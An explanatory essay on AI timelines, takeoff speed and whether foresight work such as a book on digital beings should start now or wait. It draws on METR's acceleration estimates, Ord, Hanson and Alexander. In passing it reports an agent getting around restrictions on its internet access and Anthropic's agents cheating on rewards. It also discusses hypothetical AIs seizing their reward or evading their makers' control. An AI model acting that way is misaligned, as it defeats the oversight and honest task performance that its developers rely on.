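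METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Anthropic's index of test scores was rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. The AI Futures Project uses that figure, and in August even its most aggressive model had implied less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

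The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival companies go faster. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the minor outlet Bot Mutiny, reports that the speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

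Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* recounts that some sceptics also pointed out that spending on computing power had grown even faster than the models' abilities. METR is confident that this does not explain the change. Steady growth in computing power can produce steady progress, but progress needs faster growth to speed up, and METR says that the computing power used for training grew no faster than before. The computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments and for running its AI assistants could still have had an effect.

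Staff surveys produced higher figures, which deserve less weight. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and even if each employee feels 12 times as productive, that doesn't mean the company moves 12 times as fast. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized an earlier staff survey, including for its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

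The redactions make it hard to say how much the report should shift anyone's timeline. METR's staff saw the redacted evidence, and most of those on the project came to believe in a speed-up of about two times. Their conclusion is some evidence for the speed-up, since many of them had not expected it. A few days before the report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July, although METR agrees that those models posed little risk of catastrophe.

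### Measurements that no longer reach far enough

Before November, many forecasters relied on METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of three and a half minutes. A version of Claude Mythos that METR tested in March 2026 had one of at least 16 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the best-known graph in AI forecasting no longer gives reliable figures for the models that matter most. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

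Even a perfect measurement would leave a gap in the argument, because nobody knows what time horizon an AI system needs to replace a researcher. AI Futures Project acknowledges in its August update that there may be no finite horizon that is enough, so it adds a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.

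The method takes the speed-up, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers 2 times as fast, that the remainder doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would need a speed-up of 20 times. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Small changes in the inputs move this date a long way:

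| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (average answer in an Anthropic staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 10 months (a more cautious guess) | early 2030 |
| 1.04 times (Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 5 months | spring 2030 |

The lower bound comes from a METR study that found programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. These figures are probably too low, as METR itself thought, because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. The other of the two best sources for the present speed-up is a survey that probably exaggerates it. Using one source rather than the other changes the date by two and a half years.

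In August Kokotajlo noted that programmers' speed-up, time horizons and AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and saw this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. Even so, in November he and his colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. They again used several methods. Extending recent progress in research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, extending Anthropic's automation figures gave late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median was February 2027. These methods agree fairly well, but most depend on data from the same company, so an error in that data would shift most of the dates together.

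Anthropic's automation figures need similar care because the company used its own models to make the ratings. It says that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1 per cent of its AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. The share of work at the next level up, which seems to mean full autonomy, was still zero. OpenAI's figures on how many research tasks its agents complete also come from the company selling the agents.

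In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that companies' records of everyday work point towards a later date. He compares OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI with forecasts based on METR's tests, and finds that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than in the tests. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less of this kind, whereas METR's November report covers only Anthropic. Those who expect fast progress and those who doubt it are therefore looking mostly at different companies, and either side could be right about the company it has studied.

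### A year or a decade

To estimate how much time she has left, the author needs to know both when AI takes over AI research and how long the takeoff lasts. If full automation comes in 2027 and the takeoff lasts ten years, she has more time than if it comes in 2030 and the takeoff lasts one.

The fastest scenario is a software explosion, in which AI systems improve the programs and training methods behind AI without needing more or better chips. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI does all the research and doubles the quality of AI software in six months, and that the better software can do twice as much research in the same time. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes four and a half months, and ten take under two years in total. If each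 needs three times as much work instead, the second takes nine months, and ten take almost 57 years.

Even when AI does all the research, each doubling comes faster than the last only if it takes less than twice as much work. If it takes more than that, progress slows, so full automation of AI research is not enough for an explosion. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if the software loop accelerates.

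Several things could slow even an accelerating loop. Researchers test ideas on computers, and a hundred times as many researchers cannot run a hundred times as many experiments on the same chips. A company also has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better training method. In August the AI Futures Project added training time to its forecasting model, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, also allowed a 25 per cent chance that unknown delays would stretch the stage from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI to at least six months. But he thought takeoffs of more than five years were quite unlikely once AI also speeds up chip design and production.

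MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a slower and broader transition, in which technology in general advances by a century in a decade. This depends on the growth of AI research labour, so it does not require a runaway software feedback loop. Many technologies also need laboratories, trials and factories, which is a reason to expect the transition to take years even with unlimited intelligence.

The speed of takeoff matters as much to the author as its starting date. If the transition took ten years, she would have time to observe what digital beings are like, use AI to improve her book, and publish it while parliaments were still deciding. A one-year software explosion would be over before most publishers could print the book. There is less evidence about the speed than about the starting date, because nobody has yet seen AI do all of the research.

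### Reasons to expect no explosion

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people move too quickly from figures about automated tasks to forecasts of an explosion. A company can delegate a task to AI without automating it, automate many tasks without automating the whole process of research, and automate the process without making faster progress. His main example is programming. In 2025 many people expected software output to explode and programmers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need programmers, and it is unclear how much users have benefited.

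Narayanan expects the same pattern in research, with AI taking over any task that people understand well enough to specify and people doing the vaguer work in between, which will limit the overall speed. A reader of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, calculated that if half of a programmer's time goes on essential work that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding can at most double the output.

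He also worries that faster researchers may not mean faster science. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and if everyone consults the same few AI models, they may all pursue the same ideas. (Anthropic's agents did something like this in their work on flattery.)

METR's report, published at least six weeks after Narayanan wrote, is a partial answer. METR tries to measure how fast the models improve, which is much closer to progress than a count of automated tasks. But it uses test scores on well-specified problems, the kind Narayanan expects AI to do well on. The human bottleneck he describes could also disappear. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which he cites as his own group's work, found that agents lacked judgement, and he concedes that they could overcome this soon.

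*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) defends the broader thesis that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because firms, laws and habits take a long time to adapt, however capable the technology is. If this is right, the book on digital beings has decades in which to influence people. Narayanan and Kapoor seem willing to plan on that basis, since in 2025 they were writing a book about their thesis for publication in 2027.

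The usual reply is that slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent an intelligence explosion inside the AI companies, which adopt their own inventions at once. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Slow adoption is a good argument against only the third. It still matters a lot to an author, because if governments are slow to hand decisions to AI, they will keep needing books written for people, although machines may write the best ones.

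In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the idea of an explosion. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In one well-known estimate, economists found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and that physics limits how far hardware can improve. People who expect an explosion agree that ideas get harder to find, and the example of the doublings already includes this, but they dispute the rate. Chip density kept doubling for decades because the number of researchers grew, and an AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one. Thorstad's argument therefore puts the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

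METR reports that it saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, whether in ideas, data or computing power. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted much of the relevant evidence. This is enough reason to take an intelligence explosion in the next few years seriously, but far too weak to justify planning a career around 2027.

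### Moving the deadline

All these dates depend partly on what people decide. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He hoped this would gain "an extra year or two". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump opposed it.

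Companies have shown that they can pause some training for short periods. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models, and Anthropic said that it had suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and METR found that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before during the months when Amodei was asking everyone to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) draws this contrast in its headline. Amodei may still have been sincere, since he was asking for an industry-wide slowdown, and a company that slows down alone mostly gives its rivals a lead.

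Other proposals are more ambitious. Christiano wants companies to stop some research that makes AI more capable until they can make it safe. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would use global rules to delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040 and open data centres and AI training to outside inspection, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* (in Turkish).

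Some opponents of a slowdown share part of the worry behind it. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee giving his own opinion, supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors without real human oversight. But it argues that fear of an intelligence explosion is turning into hostility to any use of AI to improve AI, something researchers have done for years. It warns that the resulting policies could hold back medicine and economic growth and weaken the United States against its rivals.

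In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how delay would harm people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone now living will die of something, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease, so even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting.

Suppose, as a simplification, that superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise give everyone a very long life. About 0.8 per cent of the world's people die each year, and those who die during a year's delay miss their chance of that long life. Waiting is therefore worth it only if a year of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to below about 19.4 per cent. That reduction is easy to achieve while safety research is going well, but each further year of waiting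 requires a similar one. This helps to explain why Bostrom often favours moving quickly until companies are able to build the system, and then pausing briefly before they fully deploy it. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted online acknowledges that the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. For someone who cares about a future that could last millions of years, losing one year of it matters very little, so a much longer delay is worthwhile if it makes a good outcome even slightly more likely. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper's support for haste abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and writes that the AI race affects his own prospects of reaching 65, so he has as much reason as anyone to care about people already alive.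 He and Bostrom must therefore disagree partly about how dangerous developing superintelligence is and how much safer a delay could make it.

How much a slowdown helps foresight work depends on its length. An extra year or two is enough for a policy paper, or for a parliamentary committee to hear from experts, but it is less than half the five years that Ord thinks a book needs. A delay from 2030 to 2040 would give the author time to write her book on digital beings, find out what readers thought was wrong with it, and write a better one.

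## Is it better to work now or wait until more is known?

An author who has time to write only one book about digital beings might do well to wait, because in two years she may know which companies are building them, how they behave and what laws politicians are considering. A book she begins today could describe beings that nobody ever builds. But waiting uses up the time she has left before the singularity, and nobody will tell her when there is too little left to write the book.

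### Ord's reasons for working late and early

In July 2014 Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gave one general reason to do such work late and four reasons to do some of it early. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent disaster.)

The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She may discover that AI was not the greatest danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she took an unnecessary risk.

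Course setting favours an early start. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs people who can work on several, then the sooner someone notices, the fewer people will have trained for the wrong job. Ord counted his own essay as course setting.

Self-improvement is also more valuable when done early. A university degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end, because the graduate has more years to use it. Ord also counts gaining political influence and managing time better as self-improvement, as long as the benefit lasts and takes little effort to maintain.

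Ord's fourth consideration is growth. Money in a bank might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Recruiting people to a cause can increase the available labour far more, since some recruits will recruit others, and Ord thought that an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He expected the growth to level off once the people most naturally interested had joined. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its core values or collapse.

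Finally, some work has serial depth, meaning that it consists of many steps that must be done in order. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If a problem needs a long series of discoveries, someone has to begin early, however many people are available at the end. Ord was least sure about this argument, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

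He thought it quite plausible that an hour of specific research in 2014 would be worth less than a tenth of an hour of the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction would be worth ten times that later hour. On these estimates, work on growth or direction in 2014 would be worth more than a hundred times as much as specific research. He therefore wanted people to concentrate on direction, skills and growth for the next decade and leave most research on particular risks until later. He made an exception for research that would show whether a risk was credible or persuade academics to take it seriously. Ord later added another exception, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt, for early research as a hedge against the danger arriving sooner than expected.

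One reader, commenting on a copy of the essay from the Global Priorities Project, objected that a movement needs something to gather around. The reader argued that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while talking about doing research attracts people who like to talk.

### With three, ten or thirty years left

Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among a group of leading AI researchers, the median was 2050. He concluded that most of the risk from AI lay at least 25 to 35 years away. If that estimate is wrong, his balance between working now and waiting changes a great deal.

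The table repeats the calculation for three lengths of time. It assumes that research chosen today loses value at a steady rate, falling to a tenth of its original value (Ord's figure) after 30 years, that savings earn 3 per cent a year after inflation, and that a movement grows by 20 per cent a year without levelling off. The last column shows how many five-year projects, such as doctorates or influential books, could be completed one after another in each period.

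| Years left | Value of specific research chosen now, compared with the same work done at the end | Growth of savings | Growth of a movement | Five-year projects in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 1.1 times | 1.7 times | 0 |
| 10 | 46% | 1.3 times | 6 times | 2 |
| 30 | 10% | 2.4 times | 237 times | 6 |

With 30 years left, Ord's advice is good. Even if the movement stops growing long before it is 237 times as large, recruiting beats almost any research someone could do today. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that money, researchers and knowledge all have more time to compound if AI arrives late.

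If ten years are left, recruiting is still worthwhile but has to happen in the first few years, because recruits need training and then time to use it. If three years are left, the movement does not even double, and a student who begins a doctorate tomorrow will not finish it. Waiting for a clearer view gains little, since the view is already fairly clear. The main constraint becomes the number of steps that must be done one after another. People will not solve a problem in time if it still needs two successive five-year steps, so a researcher has to look for problems whose early steps somebody has already taken.

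Training is also less worthwhile when the deadline is near. Suppose a researcher can spend a year learning a skill that makes her 20 per cent more productive afterwards. With three years left, she would produce 2.4 years' worth of work instead of 3. With ten, she would produce 10.8 instead of 10. She breaks even at six. Deciding what to work on also has to be quicker, because a year spent on it takes up a third of the time if the deadline is three years away, compared with a thirtieth if it is thirty years away.

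One caveat to the first column is that nearsightedness fades only if the event really is close. An author who thinks it may come in three years or in thirty has to hurry as if it were three years away, but without the clear view that goes with a three-year deadline.

### A calculation that finishes sooner if it starts later

There is a mathematical argument for waiting, and it comes from computing. In December 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, pointed out that someone with a big enough calculation can finish it sooner by going to the beach first. (A footnote explains that the paper took two days to write.)

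They assumed Moore's law in the form that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Suppose a calculation would take N months on a computer bought today. If its owner waits s months and then buys a computer for the same money, the new one will be 2^(s/18) times as fast, and the calculation will finish after

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

If computer speed doubles every 18 months, waiting a month makes the eventual computer about 3.85 per cent faster (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 18). For a calculation that would take N months on today's computer, the first month of waiting therefore cuts the running time by about 0.0385 × N months. This is more than the month of delay if N is greater than 26. A calculation that would take less than 26 months therefore finishes soonest if it starts at once, and a longer one finishes soonest if its owner waits until computers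 are fast enough to do it in 26 months.

For a 60-month calculation, this means waiting until computers are about 2.3 times as fast (60/26), which takes about 22 months (26 × ln(60/26)). The calculation then runs for 26 months and ends in month 48, a year earlier than if it had started immediately.

| Month in which the calculation starts | Running time in months | Month in which it ends |
|---|---|---|
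| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 | 38 | 50 |
| 22 | 26 | 48 |
| 36 | 15 | 51 |
| 52 | 8 | 60 |

Someone could do nothing at all for more than four years and still not be late.

This reasoning would apply to foresight work if AI sped up every part of it, and AI tools have improved faster than computer chips did. If AI doubled the author's research and writing speed every 12 months, the threshold would fall to about 17 months. If every part of a five-year lead time sped up at that rate, she should wait 22 months before starting, and her book would have its effect in month 39 instead of month 60.

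But publishers and readers don't speed up in this way. If only the first two years are research and writing, her best wait is less than six months, and it brings the book forward by one month. Waiting also relies on a trend continuing, and *Simulations* (2012), which makes the same calculation for computer simulations, adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. And better tools may not produce proportionally better work. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that computing power had to grow exponentially to produce steady improvements in performance. On that pattern, increasing computing power a thousandfold improves performance only about ten times as much as doubling it does.

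### Why research is different

Gottbrath and colleagues assume that the owner buys one computer and keeps it until the job is done. But a researcher can start with today's tools and switch to better ones as they appear. If the owner of the 60-month calculation could move it to the newest computer every month at no cost, it would be best to start at once, and the calculation would finish in about month 31. An author who expects better AI assistance next year therefore has little reason to put off her first chapter, unless she would have to throw it away.

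She also learns by writing it. She will learn some things whatever she does, such as what the next AI systems can do and which bills come before parliament. People discover other things only by trying to solve the problem. If she drafts a voting law for digital beings, she will soon find that giving each being one vote doesn't work when a being can copy itself a thousand times before an election. She might never have learned this from two years of reading the news. We will have more of this second kind of knowledge later only if somebody does the work in the meantime.

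Her steps also depend on one another. Someone has to decide what counts as one digital being before anyone can sensibly say how many votes it gets, and legislators need both answers before they can draft anything. Other parts of the job, such as surveying the property law of fifty countries, are easy to divide among fifty people. But if a problem takes four steps of two years each, and each step requires the answer to the one before, a hundred teams will still need eight years. The earlier nine-hour estimate for space law does not apply to such problems.

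AIs doing research could take each step faster than people, but they will also have to take steps in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, criticizes the usual economic models for assuming that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. No number of today's engineers, he writes, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. AI research has similar limits. Experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell expects AI researchers to coordinate much better than people, since they can start out with the same knowledge and share all their records.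 He sees this as a large one-time improvement, after which someone has to keep inventing better ways to divide up the work.

Trammell's argument weakens the case for leaving hard problems to a late burst of AI labour. But the same limits would also slow the research that drives an intelligence explosion, which would give people more time. It would be dangerous if work on making AI more capable could easily be done in parallel but work on making it safe could not. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how far AI research can run in parallel, so nobody knows how likely this is.

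The deadline may also arrive during the wait. Gottbrath and colleagues include no deadline in their model and aim only to finish as early as possible. If some event stopped the 60-month calculation in month 22, an owner who had started immediately would have done 37 per cent of it, and one who was still waiting would have done nothing. Half a research programme can be quite useful to whoever takes it over, even though part of a calculation may be worthless.

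### Hanson for waiting, Alexander for starting

People argued for years about whether to work on AI safety now or wait. The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, was the best-known advocate of waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded in September 2019, he agreed that AI would one day deserve a fair amount of effort but said that "probably now isn't the right time". He argued that people would know more later, and would also have more to spend if they saved their resources in the meantime.

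He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 working on nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have had no idea what they were dealing with, and founding an academic field for it would have been crazy. He said the time to build a field is just before it is needed, and he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several.

Hanson did accept one argument for starting early. His 2017 Overcoming Bias post *Foom justifies AI risk efforts now* describes "foom", an explosion in which one small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours or months. People would have to prepare beforehand because nobody would get a second chance. Hanson considered foom unlikely, because innovation mostly consists of many small improvements.

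Whether human-level AI needs one breakthrough or many small advances affects when it might arrive as well as how dangerous it might be. Suppose it is 200 years away on average. If a single breakthrough could bring it about at any time, there is a half per cent chance of it next year, which Hanson agreed would be high enough to act on. If it needs thousands of small advances, the chance that they will all come next year is almost zero, and people will see them accumulating.

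In his 2022 Overcoming Bias post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Robin Hanson compared the risk of AI escaping control to that of company managers and generals, who sometimes stop obeying the people they work for. Societies already have ways to deal with this, and have usually designed them by looking closely at how particular organisations work. He noted that the machine learning systems of the day were improving gradually, were close to one another in ability, and didn't seem "remotely inclined to mount a coup".

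In *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued against waiting. He was more than 95 per cent confident that AI would eventually far surpass people and that human survival would then depend on its goals. He was only about 50 per cent confident that useful research was already possible and that it would be unwise to postpone it. His readers suggested that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he would have told people to keep their punch cards in a locked box.

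Alexander replied that some problems belong to very broad classes of mind, so people can study them without knowing how anyone will build the machine. He gave three examples:

- An AI that learns from rewards might take control of the reward instead of doing its job, much as some people with electrodes in their brains press the button thousands of times an hour. Researchers call this wireheading.
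- An AI that multiplies probabilities by payoffs might obey anyone who threatens it with a large enough punishment, however incredible the threat. This is a version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God.
- An AI might carry out the words of an order and ignore its meaning, and end world hunger by killing the hungry.

He had three reasons not to leave these problems to people who would understand AI better. Their experience might mislead them, since a design that behaves well at human level could fail once it is intelligent enough to evade its makers' control. The step from human level to superintelligence might take only days or months. And even without such surprises, 25 years was not long, given that philosophers had been thinking about Pascal's Wager for 345 years without finding a general solution.

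*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, another reply to Hanson, led to an argument about whether solving problems depends mostly on the total resources devoted to them. Hanson held that it does, so people could make one big push once they saw trouble coming. A commenter answered that 50 mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that 50 Einsteins would not have discovered general relativity 50 times as fast. A third view was that many independent teams help if the problem needs only one breakthrough, because each team has its own chance of making it.

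Hanson's advice to save also works better for money than for people. A donor can invest $1,000 and spend more later, but a philosopher who does nothing in 2015 cannot save that year for use in 2026. The post's author added that once the danger is plain, plenty of people will pay for research, but people able to do it will be scarce.

### Who was right?

Hanson's timeline looks too long. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI around 2050 if it comes this century, and by early 2026 many experts were predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. Nobody has yet built AI that outdoes professionals at everything, so he could still be right. But his comparison with the year 1000 depended on people being wrong by a factor of ten or more about how soon they would need the field. If AGI comes in 2050 or before,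 those who began building the field in 2015 were at most 35 years early.

Hanson did better on how AI would develop. Several companies have competed closely, AI abilities have mostly risen step by step, and AI systems have made research far more productive. Anthropic's alignment agents, for example, cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. If a researcher's hour also cost $150 in 2015, a donor who invested that sum at 5 per cent a year would have about $257 in 2026, enough for 64 hours of the agents' time. Hanson's advice to save the money was excellent for well-defined problems where progress can be scored.

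But those agents drew on published research, and if everyone had saved their money, there would have been nothing for them to read.

Of Alexander's three problems, the one about rewards was the most useful to raise. He had argued that future AI would almost certainly use either reward learning or formal decision-making, and companies now train their models partly by rewarding success. The cheating by Anthropic's agents was similar to wireheading, but milder. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which *Timeline of AI safety* calls a landmark paper, included reward gaming among the problems researchers could study in the machine learning of the time. Early thinkers thus foresaw this problem, and others could begin work on it well before it affected systems that millions of people use.

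Pascal's Wager appears to have mattered little so far. Chatbots learn from human writing and do not choose each word by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, so a threat of infinite punishment has no special influence on them. A researcher who had devoted the years since 2015 to that problem would illustrate what Ord calls nearsightedness.

The problem of an AI misunderstanding orders has changed. Alexander expected that programmers would have to build in respect for what people mean from the ground up. Language models instead learned most of that understanding from human text, and companies can now write their model specifications in ordinary language. The remaining questions are whether a system will act on what it understands and what it should do when people's values conflict. Alexander also raised the second question, asking how an AI should weigh safety against freedom.

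Some early questions went out of date because companies answered them before theorists did. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* agreed with Hanson that there would be even more work to do later, but listed questions worth working on immediately. One was whether to build AI agents that pursue goals or only tools and question-answering systems, and companies have since built agents. Another was what sort of world people want after AGI, which is just as open now.

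Field-building has probably been worth the effort, as Ord expected. Anthropic was able to find experienced safety researchers to compare with its agents, which would have been impossible if people had waited for the first convincing systems before training anyone. But the same growth also did harm, which Ord had partly foreseen. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the founding of OpenAI in 2015 as a sign that safety was becoming mainstream, and OpenAI has since done as much as any company to bring the deadline closer. Whether the movement's early growth did more good than harm depends on whether someone else would have built the same systems just as soon.

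Ord's 2014 plan set aside a decade for direction, skills and growth. That decade has ended, so following his plan now means doing different work, and his current median estimate for transformative AI leaves about 12 years. Hanson wanted to wait for concrete systems. These now exist for much of AI safety, so even by his reasoning it is now better to start.

For the book on digital beings, the answer depends on the chapter. Nobody knows whether such beings will live for years or for the length of one conversation, or whether they will want anything a court could give them. An author who drafts detailed property rules for them today may well have to discard them. It is safer to begin now with the chapter on what should count as one being when a being can be copied. That question will matter under almost any design, it is hard enough to need several attempts, and the chapters on votes and property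 can't be written until it is addressed.

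## How should an uncertain deadline affect the choice of projects?

The writer working on the book about digital beings can safely start the chapter on copying, but she still has to decide whether to publish it in the book or as an essay. The book could change how a generation of legislators thinks about the subject, or it could come out too late for anyone to change anything. An essay would be out within weeks but would probably do less good. The forecasts differ by decades, so she needs a way to choose without first picking a year.

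### A rule for choosing

She can go through the dates on which the deadline might fall, ask how much good a project would do in each case, and weight each answer by the chance of that date:

value = sum, over all dates later than the lead time, of (chance that the deadline falls on that date) × (leverage at that date)

*Leverage* is the good that a unit of effort does if the deadline falls on a given date. If the deadline comes before the lead time has passed, the effort does no good because the work is not yet out.

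Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the deadline is two years away, a 30 per cent chance that it is eight years away and a 50 per cent chance that it is thirty years away. If an hour of work does the same good in all three cases, a project with a three-year lead time keeps 80 per cent of its value and one with a ten-year lead time keeps 50 per cent. Under this assumption, the share a project keeps equals its *survival probability*, the chance that it takes effect before the deadline.

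The rule compares projects per hour of work, so if the book takes two years to write, she should compare it with two years' worth of essays rather than a single essay.

### Ord's second book

Ord wasn't sure he should start *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. There turned out to be enough time. He now meets people working on the biggest risks who say the book inspired them, and he counts it among the best things he has done. Even so, he later thought it was too late to write another.

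In *Broad Timelines* he decides that he had overrated this argument. He estimates that a book takes five years to have an effect, and that there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving in that time. If the book is worthless when late and fully valuable otherwise, its expected value is 80 per cent of what it would be with no deadline. The risk of being late is therefore a reason to lower the estimate of the book's value by a fifth rather than to give up on the book. This risk is easy to overrate because the thought of finishing too late is alarming.

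A book is worth less under Kokotajlo's forecast, which was for AI as good as top human experts. He gave about a 10 per cent chance of such AI within one year, and his median was about four years away, so a book with a five-year lead time would keep about half its value.

A one-year project also loses about 10 per cent of its expected value on Kokotajlo's forecast. Ord sees only a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI in the first three years, so on his forecast the loss is perhaps 2 or 3 per cent, which is small enough to ignore.

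| Whose forecast | One-year project keeps | Book keeps | How valuable the book must be, for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | nearly 100% | 80% | about 1.25 times the short project |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | about 50% | about 1.8 times the short project |

Kokotajlo and Ord are forecasting different events, so the rows are not directly comparable. AI could match top experts some time before it doubles the rate of technological progress, and Kokotajlo would presumably give a book better odds of coming out before Ord's event than before his own. Neither event is exactly what would make a book on digital beings useless.

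Still, neither multiple is very large. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after she allows for AI timelines. His example is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined. This example favours his argument, since most new organisations achieve nothing like that. An author estimating the value of her book should first multiply by the chance that it succeeds.

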